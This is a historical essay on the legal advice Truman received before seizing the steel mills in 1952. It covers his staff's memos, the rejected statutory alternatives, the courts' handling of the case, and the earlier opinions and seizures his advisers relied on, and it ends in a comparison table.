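# The private legal advice Truman received before seizing the steel mills

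## What was the steel seizure, and who advised Truman on the law?

The steel seizure was President Harry Truman's takeover of most of the American steel industry on the night of April 8, 1952, during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and Truman believed the armed forces could not do without the steel. No statute gave him the power to take the mills as he did, so he rested the order on the Constitution. He and his closest aides expected to win if the companies took them to the Supreme Court. On April 29 Judge David Pine, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled the seizure illegal and ordered the government to end it. An appeals court let the government keep the mills temporarily. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (*Youngstown*).

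### The dispute

By the spring of 1952, American troops had been fighting in Korea for nearly two years. Congress had never declared war, though Truman had proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950. The war had brought inflation at home, which led to controls on wages and prices. The Wage Stabilization Board, made up of public, industry and union members, handled wages, while the Office of Price Stabilization handled prices. The board could therefore recommend a raise without settling whether the employer could pass the cost on to customers, which was the issue at the center of the steel dispute.

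The steelworkers had had no raise since December 1950, and their contract ran out at the end of 1951. When talks with the companies produced no agreement, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board on December 22, and the union put off its strike while the board worked. The board reported on March 20, 1952. Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, puts the board's proposal at 26 cents an hour. In his radio and television address of April 8 (Truman Library, 1952), Truman gave a smaller figure, a general raise averaging 13¼ cents during 1952, which excluded holiday pay and extra pay for Sundays. The board also recommended a union shop, in which new employees would have to join the union.

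Feller (2003), one of the union's lawyers, explains from the union's side in *Thoughts about the Steel Seizure Case* how it came to do so well. The public members could not form a majority alone, and the industry members, according to reports that reached Feller, took a hard line, so the public members made their deal with labor. The union accepted the result at once, but the companies refused to pay unless the government let them raise the price of steel by $12 a ton.

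Truman said in his broadcast that the companies were earning about $19.50 a ton and that the price-control law already entitled them to nearly $3 more. The board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton. If they absorbed that, they would still clear $17 or $18, compared with an average of a little over $11 in the three years before Korea. With the $12 price increase, they would clear $26 or $27. These figures come from a speech attacking the companies, which insisted that they could not afford the raise without a price increase. But Feller also thought that price was the real issue, and the outcome supports him, since the companies settled that summer after the government allowed a price increase almost twice what its own formula permitted.

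On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, and the mills began to bank their fires. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* gives the time of Truman's order as 9:50 p.m., a little over two hours before the deadline. He went on the air at 10:30 to explain it.

### What changed at the mills

Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, took possession of the mills at midnight by telegram. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Perlman, 1952), the government's request for Supreme Court review, reprinted the text. Sawyer appointed each company's president "Operating Manager for the United States" of that company and asked him to wire back his acceptance. The managers were to fly the American flag, post a notice of the takeover, go on making and selling steel as before, and open separate books for the period of government operation. The companies could keep paying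 dividends. Feller recalled that nothing really happened except that the flag went up. Korman gives the number of mills seized as 88, while the caption to a Truman Library (1952) photograph of Sawyer signing the papers gives the number of companies as 74.

Kayle (2003), who was a lawyer on Truman's staff, points out in *A View from the Inside* that the separate books would have let the government work out any losses and repay them. That mattered in court because a company that can get its money back later has a weaker case for stopping the government now.

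The seizure changed the workers' legal position. Perlman argued that they had become government employees, with a duty not to strike against the government. Philip Murray, the union's president, called off the walkout immediately. Feller adds that Murray had a practical reason to do so. He wanted to avoid what had happened to John L. Lewis, whose union was heavily fined for contempt of court after Lewis took the coal miners out on strike while the government held the mines.

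The order also let Sawyer set the terms of employment, so he could grant the raise the companies had refused. Korman writes that Truman hoped the threat of a raise would push them to settle quickly. The union's chief lawyer, Arthur Goldberg, told Feller that Sawyer was slow to use this power.

### The legal terms

The government defended the seizure as an exercise of inherent power, which is authority that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without a statute. Its lawyers cited the passages of Article II that give the president the executive power, make him commander in chief and charge him with seeing that the laws are carried out. None of these mentions taking private property. The lawyers argued that the power followed from all of them together, and they told Judge Pine that history and earlier court decisions supported it. Two statutes let the government take property under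 set conditions. Justice Hugo Black noted in the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the government admitted it had not met those conditions and called the procedure under one of the statutes too cumbersome for the crisis.

The obvious alternative was the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed in 1947 over Truman's veto. It gave no power to seize plants. Under its emergency provisions, the president first appointed a board of inquiry. Once the board had reported, the government could ask a court to forbid the strike for 80 days. If mediation still failed, the workers voted in secret on the employer's last offer, and then the union could strike. Truman told the public that the mills would stand idle for a week or two while the board did its work, and that the union had already held off for 99 days. Korman writes that Truman and his staff never seriously considered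 using the act. That may be too strong, since the Truman Library's *Steel Strike, 1952* folder contains a memo on whether to invoke it and another giving reasons not to.

The companies wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an action while the case is still going on. A judge normally asks whether the plaintiff would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later, and weighs that harm against the damage the order would do to the other side and to the public. The judge can therefore refuse an injunction without deciding whether the action was lawful. Truman's staff was partly counting on this. Kayle recalled that they saw a good chance of the constitutional question never coming up, and that they expected to win at the Supreme Court if it did. In early April, the first of these forecasts was safer than the second.

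### From the order to the ruling

Less than an hour after the broadcast, lawyers for two of the companies arrived at the Washington home of Judge Walter Bastian, who declined to act until he had heard from the government. The next day Judge Alexander Holtzoff, a former Justice Department official whom Truman had appointed, refused to issue a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a court can grant before it considers a preliminary injunction. He was reluctant to nullify an act of the president and thought the threat of immediate harm to the companies was too remote.

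The case then passed to Judge Pine, who heard it on April 24 and 25. Both sides expected to argue about injury and remedies, but Pine pressed them on the Constitution. Holmes Baldridge, the assistant attorney general arguing for the government, told him that the courts could not restrain the president and that only elections and impeachment limited a president's power. According to Korman, this argument shocked nearly everyone in the administration. Kayle blamed Baldridge for goading the judge into the constitutional ruling that the staff had hoped to avoid. Kayle had an interest in that explanation because it faulted Baldridge's courtroom argument rather than the legal advice, but Korman's account of the hearing supports much of it.

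Pine dated his opinion April 29 and signed the formal orders the next day, which is why the Supreme Court's opinion gives April 30 as the date of the injunction. According to Perlman, the union called its strike fifteen minutes after the decision. By midnight about 650,000 workers had left plants that made 95 percent of the country's steel. On April 30 the Court of Appeals voted five to four to suspend Pine's orders long enough for the government to take the case to the Supreme Court. It also refused to stop Sawyer from raising wages in the meantime.

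That refusal nearly ended the dispute. Truman summoned both sides to the White House for May 3, in telegrams published by the Truman Library (1952), and asked the union to restart the mills. At the meeting he told the companies that Sawyer was ready to change wages. Goldberg called Feller, who was waiting in a union office nearby, and told him to start drafting a settlement. Then word arrived that the Supreme Court had agreed to take the case and had barred any change in pay until it ruled. The companies no longer had a reason to compromise, and the talks stopped.

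The justices heard arguments beginning May 12 and ruled on June 2. Feller, who was in the courtroom, slipped out to a public telephone to tell Murray, who at first did not believe him and then called the strike. The strike lasted more than seven weeks, until July 24, though Feller remembered it half a century later as lasting three. Kayle, writing about as long afterward, said the appeals court had reversed Pine's decision, when it had only granted a temporary stay. Both errors are minor, but much of what historians know about Truman's private advice comes from participants' memories that are just as old.

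### The people around Truman

Korman reports that Truman privately consulted Chief Justice Fred Vinson before the seizure. Apart from that, a president in 1952 would get legal advice from the Justice Department and his own staff.

The attorney general heads the Justice Department and is the government's chief legal adviser. The post was vacant in April 1952 because Truman had dismissed J. Howard McGrath days before the seizure. Philip Perlman, the solicitor general, was filling in. The solicitor general argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court, and Perlman went on to argue this one. Baldridge, who ran the department's Claims Division, handled the case in the trial court.

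The senior lawyer at the White House was Charles Murphy, counsel to the president. He worked for Truman personally, on speeches and legislation as well as law. In the *Milton P. Kayle Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1983), Kayle described a staff in two teams, one under Murphy and the other under John Steelman. Steelman was Truman's labor mediator and, from the end of March, also acting head of defense mobilization, after Charles Wilson resigned that post in a quarrel over steel prices. Steelman ran the last failed talks before the strike deadline. His team kept in contact with industry and Murphy's with labor, though Kayle remembered the steel crisis as a joint effort.

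David Stowe was the administrative assistant on Murphy's team who handled labor matters. The career summary in *Oral History Interview with David H. Stowe* (Johnson, 1989) goes from the Bureau of the Budget to the White House to labor arbitration and includes no legal post. Stowe mattered because he and Murphy attended Truman's early morning staff meeting in the Oval Office, and Kayle did not. If anything Kayle wrote about the law reached Truman, it went through Stowe or Murphy.

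Kayle was 29, a Harvard Law School graduate who had joined the staff in September 1951. Stowe had recruited him partly by telling him that Murphy needed help with legal work. Kayle had already made up his mind about the Taft-Hartley Act. In 1948 he had written a union-backed study of its workings for a research group, and he later called the result "a pejorative report". He also told Johnson that Murphy's team sympathized with the labor movement.

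Sawyer was closer to a client than an adviser. He had to carry out the order, and he held the power over wages. The case bears his name because the companies sued him rather than Truman, asking the court to restrain the president's action by restraining the secretary carrying it out.

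## What did Truman's staff and the Justice Department tell him before the seizure?

Truman's staff and the Justice Department told him that the Constitution let him take the mills and that he would probably win if the companies sued. At least one staff lawyer, Milton Kayle, also warned in writing that the legal basis was questionable, if his memory half a century later is right. Most of this advice came between March 20, when the wage board reported, and the day Truman signed the order nineteen days later. The Truman Library's lists of its steel files give little more than memo titles for that period, so much of the reasoning has to come from what the government's lawyers argued afterwards and what aides remembered.

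### The paper trail

Kayle said he sent his memo to David Stowe, so Stowe's papers are the natural place to look for it. The Truman Library's *Steel Strike, 1952* folder from those papers holds a memo on the seizure power in section 18 of the draft law and another headed "Statutory Authorization for Seizure". Two more contain almost identically worded questions about whether to invoke the Taft-Hartley Act, and a fifth lists reasons not to. The library gives no date for any of the five. The two on whether to use Taft-Hartley were probably written before April 8. The list of reasons could as easily come from late April, when the government had to defend in court its decision not to use the act.

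The dated papers are of limited help. Kayle and Harold Enarson, who worked for John Steelman, sent Stowe a memo on March 28. A second Stowe folder with the same title contains a memo to Truman from Leon Keyserling, his chief economic adviser, written the same day, and an undated letter to Truman from Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense. Neither Keyserling nor Lovett held a legal post, and they probably wrote about inflation and military supply.

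Neither folder lists a memo by Kayle dated April 1. The memo may be one of the undated items (one is listed only as "The Steel Case"), or it may be in Kayle's own papers, which the library also holds. The folders also don't list any Justice Department opinion from before April 8 on seizing the mills. The only item that names a department official is an undated memo to Holmes Baldridge, who later argued the case before Judge Pine.

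Only fragments of the Justice Department's advice survive. The encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Controversy* says that department attorneys assured Truman of his inherent power, but it cites no document. Kayle told Johnson in 1982 that he had analyzed "various proposals" from the department, which sounds more like a set of options than a single considered opinion. He did not say when the proposals arrived. Korman traces much of Truman's legal position to a memo that Tom Clark wrote while he was at the Justice Department, before he joined the Supreme Court. Quite possibly, the department wrote no new opinion in the spring of 1952 and relied on Clark's memo.

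Some of the advice was probably never written down. Steelman told Morrissey (1963), in *Dr. John R. Steelman Oral History Interview, January 15, 1963*, that the senior staff gathered around Truman's desk in the morning and that Truman called on each of them in turn. Steelman remembered the talk as free and intimate. Staff could have raised legal concerns at these meetings without anyone recording them.

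### The five options

An injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act would have kept the mills running for 80 days without any new claim of presidential power. The staff objected mainly that it would settle nothing. Kayle told Johnson that it would only have prolonged the stalemate for 80 more days and left Truman in the same spot. A government lawyer made the same argument in court that April, according to a transcript at Lone Dissent, an online collection of Supreme Court records. The lawyer said that the union had already waited 99 days, longer than the act could have required, and that seizure would be the only option left once the 80 days ran out. Feller added in the union's brief to the Supreme Court that a Taft-Hartley board could not recommend terms, which the Wage Stabilization Board had already done.

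The staff also considered which side would be under pressure. An injunction would have kept the workers at their old wages and cost the companies nothing. Kayle wrote in 2003 that the administration wanted the industry to know it could not rely on the government using the act. According to Korman, the union liked neither course but preferred seizure because it at least offered a chance of a raise. Kayle and Stowe already disliked the act's emergency provisions. They had worked on a statement meant to persuade Truman to fix the act's bad features instead of demanding its full repeal, and Kayle singled out the emergency provisions as one of those features.

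The argument about delay is the most reasonable one, but it has a flaw. Truman said he was seizing the mills because the armed forces could not do without steel, yet the Taft-Hartley Act offered 80 days of steel after a stoppage that he himself put at a week or two. The act also did not provide for seizure when the 80 days were up. It told the president to report to Congress and recommend what to do next.

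Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the 1948 draft law, came closer to what Truman wanted because in it Congress had granted a power to seize plants. The president could place an order for military supplies and take over a plant that failed to fill it or give it priority. In early April the industry was producing record amounts of steel, so the government had no such failure to cite. It would have had to place its orders, let the strike begin and wait for deliveries to stop. Much of the steel also reached the troops as shells, bombs and engines made by other firms, so it would have been harder to identify an order that a steel company had refused.

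In 2003, Kayle objected to the statutory seizure laws as a group, for their "complicated and indecisive enforcement consequences", without naming section 18. The memo in Stowe's folder shows that somebody studied section 18 separately. It is unclear who rejected section 18, or on whose advice.

Kayle had worked on the Defense Production Act as a lawyer at the Office of Defense Mobilization from February to September 1951, where his main job was that year's amendments to the act. Congress had passed it in 1950 to set priorities for war material and to control wages and prices. The act also let the government take property, but land and buildings had to be taken through condemnation, a court proceeding in which the government pays for what it takes. The government called this procedure too cumbersome, which is a fair objection to using it for a temporary takeover of dozens of companies in one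 night. But the crisis had developed over months. Truman had sent the dispute to the wage board in December, and the companies had been refusing the board's terms since March.

Truman could also have asked Congress for a law authorizing the seizure. Korman says he declined because he believed Congress would not act quickly enough. Speed was a concern by April 4, when the union gave its strike notice, but less so in March. Truman may also have worried that if he asked for the power to seize the mills and did not get it, he would find it much harder to claim afterwards that he already had it. His influence in Congress had collapsed by 1952, though no aide is on record as having raised this concern. Congress soon showed that it leaned against the seizure, and by April 21 the Senate was discussing an amendment to keep money in a pending spending bill from going to the steel operation.

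After seizing the mills, Truman told Congress in a message on April 9 that he had acted "with the utmost reluctance" because the alternatives, beginning with a shutdown, looked worse (Harry S. Truman Library, 1952). He said he would follow whatever Congress decided. But Howard Westwood, one of the companies' lawyers, wrote that Truman plainly did not want Congress to act, in *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977), a review of Maeva Marcus's history of the same name.

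That left inherent power, which Truman could use by signing an order, without waiting for a company to default. Sawyer could then threaten the companies with a wage increase from the first day. Korman writes that Truman's advisers urged him to take this course. The order was vaguer than the advice. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that it cited both the Constitution and the laws of the United States. The Justice Department said only later, in the trial court, that Truman had acted without any statute.

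The claim depended on there being a genuine emergency, and Truman's advisers all agreed that there was one. According to Korman, they warned him that some kinds of ammunition were already short and that a strike could stop work on power plants, railroads, ships and machine tools and slow the making of atomic weapons. Truman repeated much of this in his broadcast and said, in the Truman Library's text, that the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defense. Kayle had canvassed the Defense Department, which had the most to lose from a strike, about the emergency and was reassured that it was real. This question of fact was the only part of the advice that the staff verified. By 1982 Kayle had changed his mind, and he told Johnson that the shortages had turned out not to exist.

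### Kayle's memo of April 1

Kayle described the memo in one sentence of his 2003 essay, where he said he wrote to Stowe on April 1, 1952, and "pointed out the questionable legal basis of seizure". He concluded from this that the president and his advisers clearly knew the Supreme Court might rule against them.

The memo does not fully support the conclusion. It shows that Stowe had the warning, but Stowe was not the staff's lawyer, and Kayle did not say whether Stowe passed it to Charles Murphy or raised it with Truman. The warning could easily have reached Truman, but that is a guess based on office habits: Stowe attended the morning meetings, and Steelman remembered Truman taking a great load of documents home every night.

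It is also unclear what Kayle meant by the basis of seizure. On April 1 the union had not yet called its strike, and the staff may still have been comparing section 18 with the Constitution. Doubts about every legal route would have been a broader warning than doubts about inherent power alone. The word "questionable" could mean anything from a lawyer's routine caution to a prediction of defeat.

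The memo probably existed and probably said roughly what Kayle reported, but it is much less certain that Truman ever heard of it. One reason to doubt the memo existed is that Kayle was answering the charge that Truman got bad advice, and a written warning would show that the staff had seen the risk. Another is that when Johnson asked him in 1982 about a memo he hoped to find in the files, Kayle described a different one, a paragraph on what was wrong with the Supreme Court's decision, which he wrote for Murphy the day after the ruling. But he gave an exact date and a named recipient for the warning, which people seldom remember after fifty years, so he may well have had a copy in front of him.

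Kayle saw no conflict between the warning and the staff's confidence. He wrote that they knew they might lose in the Supreme Court, but that Truman and the key members of the staff felt the government would prevail. A lawyer can think an argument is weak and still expect a friendly court to accept it. The staff does not seem to have asked how bad a loss would be, at least in anything Kayle or Korman reports, even though a defeat in the Supreme Court would bring the strike that the seizure was supposed to prevent.

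### Why the staff thought the courts would avoid the Constitution

The staff had a second reason for confidence, which did not depend on Truman being right about his powers. They expected a judge asked for an injunction to consider only the harm to each side. The government faced a halt to steel production in wartime, while the staff thought the companies faced a flag over the plant and perhaps some losses, which the separate books would let the government repay. Kayle added that judges traditionally avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case without it.

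In its brief to the Supreme Court, also at Lone Dissent, the government argued that the issue was whether any damage to the companies outweighed the injury to the public. It said the companies could sue for money if they were harmed, under the Tucker Act, the law that lets people bring claims against the United States in the Court of Claims.

Kayle's account of this plan dates from 2003, but two things from April 1952 suggest that he did not work it out after the event. Sawyer's telegram on the night of the seizure told the companies to keep separate books. And when the companies asked Judge Pine for a full trial on the earliest possible date, the Justice Department resisted, saying it needed time to prepare. A government eager to have its constitutional powers confirmed would have had less reason to stall. This is not proof, since lawyers ask for more time in all sorts of cases, but it fits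 the plan Kayle described.

The best evidence that the plan was sensible comes from Westwood, who had spent April 1952 trying to defeat the government. He wrote that the lawyers for both sides thought it "most unlikely, not to say unthinkable" that a judge would settle the constitutional issue on a motion for a preliminary injunction. The companies' lawyers were also afraid that a judge might send them to the Court of Claims. Judge Holtzoff's refusal to intervene on April 9 was what the staff would have hoped for. Westwood thought it all but certain that the Court of Appeals would have reversed Judge Pine without a final ruling on the Constitution if it had decided the government's appeal. He had no reason to flatter Truman's advisers, and elsewhere in the review he called them persistently blind.

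Still, the plan had two weaknesses that a careful lawyer could have seen before April 8. The first was that the companies might not be able to recover compensation. The government wrote in its own brief only that it was "highly probable, if not absolutely certain" that they had a sufficient remedy under the Tucker Act. They could collect if the seizure was lawful, but the United States might not have to pay for something its officers had no legal power to do. If the companies could not collect, the harm to them would be irreparable. A judge deciding whether money would make the companies whole therefore had to consider whether the seizure was legal, which was the question the staff hoped to keep out of court. Justice Black later relied on this doubt when he explained why the Supreme Court could decide the case at once.

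The other weakness was wages. The seizure was useful to Truman because Sawyer could threaten to raise pay, but a raise is nearly impossible to take back. Westwood explained that even if the companies eventually won on the constitutional question, they would still lose, because the union would start its next negotiation from the higher wage. When Holtzoff turned the companies down, he had hinted that a showing of harm might change his mind. On April 20 Sawyer announced that he would order some increase, without saying how much or when. So the staff was counting on the threat of a raise to scare the companies into settling without convincing the judge that a raise would seriously harm them.

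### Other doubts inside the government

Apart from Kayle's memo, the recorded doubts are few and late. Sawyer, who had to carry out the order, was slow to use his power over wages, as Goldberg told Feller. An April 23 letter to Roger Putnam, the official in charge of economic stabilization, apparently written by Sawyer, also required the attorney general to approve the legality of any wage changes. Both signs of caution came after the seizure and concerned wages, so they do not show that Sawyer questioned the seizure itself or raised such doubts with Truman before April 8.

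Steelman told Morrissey that he might question a course of action until Truman had decided on it, but never afterwards. Though he was speaking generally and did not mention steel, this practice may explain part of the silence. If the rest of the staff behaved the same way, they would have raised any doubts in the last days of March and the first week of April, mostly in conversation, and then stopped.

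The administration's shock at Baldridge's argument before Judge Pine also suggests that the staff had imagined a more modest claim. Westwood thought the criticism of Baldridge unfair, because the government never managed to state a less extreme position, even in the Supreme Court. He has a point, since once the staff had set aside every statute, somebody needed to work out the limits of the president's own power. If anyone did that before April 8, the lawyers who argued the case didn't use it.

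### Truman's own view of his power

Truman may not have needed much persuading. Ken Hechler, who researched history for him at the White House, argued in *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills* (2003) that the seizure followed from a view of the presidency that Truman had held for years. Hechler cited a precedent from 1951, when Truman wanted to send American troops to Europe and Senator Robert Taft and others in Congress tried to require congressional approval first. Truman insisted that he did not need it and got his way, and nobody tested the question in court.

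He may have drawn the wrong lesson from that success. Sending soldiers abroad is much closer to a commander in chief's usual work than running private steel mills in Ohio. Hechler's examples from labor disputes also count against the seizure, because in both Truman either asked Congress for authority or already had it. During the railroad strike of 1946, he went before Congress and asked for a law to draft the strikers into the army. In the coal strike later that year, for which John L. Lewis's union was fined, the government already held the mines under a wartime statute, as Feller notes.

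Hechler also quotes the passage from Theodore Roosevelt's autobiography that he says bolstered Truman's view. Roosevelt held that only specific restrictions limited the executive power, but he counted among them any that Congress imposed "under its constitutional powers". So even Roosevelt's theory required checking whether Congress had already restricted what a president could do about a strike, starting with the Taft-Hartley Act.

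According to Hechler, Truman often wanted research to fill out principles he had already settled on. The night before he fired General MacArthur, for example, Truman asked Hechler for a memo on Lincoln's troubles with General McClellan. Korman says Truman could not imagine that a president might lack the power to seize the mills. If both men are right, a note from a 29-year-old lawyer calling the legal basis questionable would have had little chance of changing Truman's mind.

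Writers like to illustrate this confidence with Truman's remark that the president has the power "to keep the country from going to hell". Korman says Truman told this to his staff, in a passage about how he chose to rely on inherent power. The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) places the remark after the seizure, as his response to news of public opposition, and gives a longer version that begins "Tell 'em to read the Constitution". The second account is more likely to be right about the timing, because the opening words make sense only as a reply to critics and the nationwide outcry began after April 8. The two accounts need not conflict, since Korman does not date the remark and the person who told Truman about the opposition was probably a member of his staff.

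So the remark is poor evidence of what Truman believed while he was deciding. So is his statement at a press conference in May, after the Supreme Court had heard the case, that the president had the power to seize and that neither Congress nor the courts could take it away. By then he was defending a seizure he had already ordered, and his spokesman had to issue a clarification. The argument over troops for Europe is better evidence, because it shows him acting on much the same view a year before the seizure.

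## Which earlier opinions and seizures made the advisers confident?

Truman's advisers were confident that the courts would uphold a seizure because earlier presidents had seized private businesses, sometimes without a statute authorizing it, and the Supreme Court had never struck down one of those seizures. Several attorneys general had also written that a president had emergency powers of this kind. But the Court had never ruled that a president could prevent a strike by taking over an industry without authorization from Congress.

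### Clark's letter

Tom Clark was attorney general from 1945 to 1949, according to Hess's *Oral History Interview Tom C. Clark*, and then joined the Supreme Court, where he voted against the steel seizure. As attorney general, he wrote to a Senate committee that the president's inherent power to deal with emergencies was "exceedingly great". The letter was probably the basis for much of Truman's legal position in 1952.

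The evidence points to early 1949 as the date of the letter, though *Chief Justice Fred M. Vinson of Kentucky* (St. Clair and Gugin, 2002) dates it to 1947. On February 3, 1949, a reporter asked Truman whether his new labor bill was meant to keep a right to seek injunctions against national emergency strikes. Truman answered that the president's powers were already sufficient and that the attorney general had told him so, adding "I think he ought to know" (transcript, Truman Library, 1949).

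Two writers in the Trotskyist press described the document that same month. Preis (1949) called it a memorandum to the Senate labor hearings, and Green (1949) a written statement to the Senate Labor Committee. Both were hostile to Clark's claim, but they had no reason to invent the document. Clark may also have written something similar in 1947, but more likely the biographers got the date wrong, since 1947 was the year of both the Taft-Hartley Act and the Supreme Court's ruling against the coal miners' union.

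In 1949 Clark was arguing for the administration's plan to repeal the Taft-Hartley Act, and with it the 80-day injunction. The administration's own bill offered a 30-day cooling-off period for strikes that threatened national health or security. Opponents asked what the government would do if the miners or railroad workers struck anyway. Clark answered that the president could get an injunction without a statute. A hostile newspaper editorial, *No Truman Dictatorship*, described this theory as Truman's way around the problem that repeal had created for him.

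Clark's letter argued for a bill and dealt with injunctions. A president who seeks an injunction has to persuade a judge before anything happens to the other side, while one who seizes a steel mill acts first and leaves the owner to go to court. Clark's reasoning might extend to seizures, but that required a further argument, which the letter was not written to make.

The law had also not changed as Clark expected when he reassured senators that the president could cope without the Taft-Hartley Act. Congress kept the act, so in 1952 Truman had a statutory injunction available but claimed inherent power to seize the mills instead. It is much easier to argue that a president may fill a gap in the law than that he may ignore a procedure Congress has provided.

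Truman had already taken a broad view of the president's emergency powers at the 1949 press conference. He said that Washington, Jackson and Lincoln had used them, and that in an emergency the president had "immense powers to do what is right for the country". He did not mind Congress spelling them out but thought it unnecessary. When a reporter asked whether using them would require an injunction, he said he would answer if the situation ever arose. These remarks are better evidence of his thinking than anything he said after the seizure, and they show that his confidence came at least partly from legal advice.

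### What other attorneys general had written

The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Philip Perlman filed in May 1952 cited three other attorneys general but not Clark. Perlman may have thought Clark's letter about injunctions was of little use, or he may have preferred not to quote Clark in a petition to the Court on which Clark then sat.

His best authority was Robert Jackson, who by 1952 was also on the Court and also voted against the steel seizure. As attorney general, Jackson had defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, where a strike had interrupted production. Roosevelt seized the plant on June 9, 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, and did not rely on any statute that let him take it.

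Jackson started from the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Congress had passed laws to enlarge the army, strengthen the navy and send military aid abroad under the Lend-Lease Act. A president could not carry out those laws if the factories stopped, so Jackson argued that the president had the combined authority of all of them and wide discretion over how to use it. He added that a commander in chief should not let his forces be paralyzed for lack of supplies that Congress had already paid for.

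The government made nearly the same argument for Truman, with steel in place of aircraft, and its lawyers told the Supreme Court that the two situations were substantially identical. In both years the country was arming without a declared war, and a strike threatened the supply of weapons. But Truman seized most of an industry, where Roosevelt had seized one aircraft plant. There was also no Taft-Hartley Act in 1941. Jackson's argument relied on laws that Congress wanted carried out, which makes it awkward to use when Congress has also passed a law on how the president should deal with an emergency strike.

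Frank Murphy's opinion of October 4, 1939 gave the advisers much less guidance, because it didn't help them decide whether a president could act in a steel strike. The Senate had asked him about the president's emergency powers in wartime. He replied that the president had constitutional powers that nobody had specifically defined or could define, because they depended on circumstances. A president might have a duty to act in some circumstances and no right to act in others.

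Francis Biddle's formal opinion of 1944 came closest to what the advisers needed. In it, he advised Roosevelt on seizing Montgomery Ward, the retail and mail-order company, in a labor dispute. Biddle concluded that the War Labor Disputes Act, a 1943 law that let the president seize plants, covered the case. He added that even without any seizure statute, Roosevelt could lawfully have seized the company using his combined powers as chief executive and commander in chief. But Biddle's conclusion did not depend on this point, since he had already found a statute, and he was writing about a war in which the nation's existence was at stake.

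At least one attorney general had reached the opposite conclusion. During the Pennsylvania coal strike of 1902, Theodore Roosevelt seriously considered taking over the mines. In an unpublished opinion dated October 10, Attorney General Philander Knox wrote that the president had no power to do it, mainly because a coal strike in Pennsylvania was a local matter. The strike was settled before Roosevelt had to decide whether to act. The government's lawyers disclosed the opinion to the Supreme Court in a footnote in May 1952.

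Knox's reasoning was outdated by 1952, because the courts had accepted that the federal government could regulate much that he would have called local. His opinion still shows that earlier legal advice was not unanimous. Truman drew on Theodore Roosevelt's theory of the presidency, but Knox, Roosevelt's own attorney general, had told Roosevelt that he couldn't seize the mines. It is unclear whether anyone at the White House or the Justice Department knew of Knox's opinion before April 8.

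### The earlier seizures

Perlman's list of presidential seizures began with Abraham Lincoln, whose secretary of war took over the railroads and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis in April 1861. Woodrow Wilson seized the gun maker Smith & Wesson in August 1918 after the company refused mediation by the National War Labor Board. As in the steel dispute, the employer had rejected the government's process, a similarity that would have appealed to Truman's staff.

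Franklin Roosevelt ordered most of the earlier seizures. He took possession of companies or facilities twelve times before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943. Four of these seizures, involving three manufacturers and a dam project, came before the United States entered the war. The other eight, including the seizure of the coal mines in May 1943, came during the war.

The government's lawyers also pointed to how Congress had reacted. When Congress gave Lincoln statutory power over the railroads and telegraphs in 1862, the bill's Senate sponsor said that it added nothing to what the government could already do. Members made similar remarks in 1941 and 1943. In 1943 the Senate rejected an amendment that would have ratified the seizure of the coal mines, after opponents warned that ratification might cast doubt on the president's existing power.

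Those debates helped Truman, but less than his lawyers suggested. Senator Tom Connally, who wrote the 1943 bill, said no statute had explicitly authorized taking over plants because of labor trouble, and he wanted Congress to grant the power directly. He had tried to pass a similar measure in June 1941, the day after Roosevelt took the aviation plant, but the House rejected it. In 1947, as Justice Black pointed out in the steel case, Congress turned down an amendment to the Taft-Hartley bill that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. The government replied that Congress had only declined to make seizure a routine remedy and had not forbidden it. That reading is possible, but by then it was hard to claim that Congress simply agreed with the presidents.

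### The coal cases

Of the earlier seizures, Truman knew the 1946 coal seizure best. In May of that year he took over the soft-coal mines under the War Labor Disputes Act. In November the miners defied a court order and stopped work, which led to the contempt case against John L. Lewis and his union, the United Mine Workers. Attorney General Clark himself argued the government's side before the Supreme Court on January 14, 1947, and the Justice Department released his argument as *Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark* (1947). The Court upheld the contempt findings in an opinion by Chief Justice Vinson.

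The ruling helped Truman in one respect, because Perlman cited it to argue that the steelworkers could not lawfully strike while the government held the mills. The advisers could therefore expect a seizure to keep the steelworkers on the job, and it did so for three weeks.

But the case was about whether a union had to obey an injunction. A federal law barred most injunctions against strikes, and the Court held that this law did not protect the miners while the government was their employer. The mine owners were not asking for their property back. Nobody asked the Court whether Truman could have taken the mines without a statute, because he had one. That statute lapsed in 1947, and Congress did not replace it. The ruling therefore addressed what Truman could do with an industry he already lawfully held, and left open whether he could lawfully take one in 1952.

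The Supreme Court had come closer to the question in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), less than a year before the steel seizure. Pewee was one of the companies whose mines Roosevelt had taken in May 1943, about eight weeks before the War Labor Disputes Act became law. Pewee sued for its losses, and the government argued that it had only held the mines in custody and owed nothing. All the justices agreed that the government had taken the property and had to pay for any loss, though they disagreed about how to measure the loss.

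In 1952 the government's lawyers argued that the decision in *Pewee* implied that the seizure in that case had been lawful, but neither side had disputed this. A company suing for compensation has little reason to challenge a seizure's legality, because the government might not have to pay for an unlawful one. Many of the older cases also came from owners seeking compensation after a seizure. This helps explain why the Supreme Court had not clearly ruled on the president's power to seize property after ninety years of such seizures.

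The table sets out what stood behind the main items on which the advisers could rely.

| Opinion or seizure | Legal basis claimed | Seizure statute behind it? | Declared war? | Did a court rule on the seizure itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's opinion, 1939 | Undefined constitutional powers | No | No | There was no seizure |
| North American Aviation, 1941, defended by Jackson | Duty to carry out the defense laws; commander in chief | No | No | No |
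| Coal mines, 1943 | Mainly the commander in chief's powers | No | Yes | No; *Pewee* concerned compensation |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944, with Biddle's opinion | War Labor Disputes Act, with the Constitution as a fallback | Yes | Yes | An appeals court backed the government, but the Supreme Court vacated the judgment |
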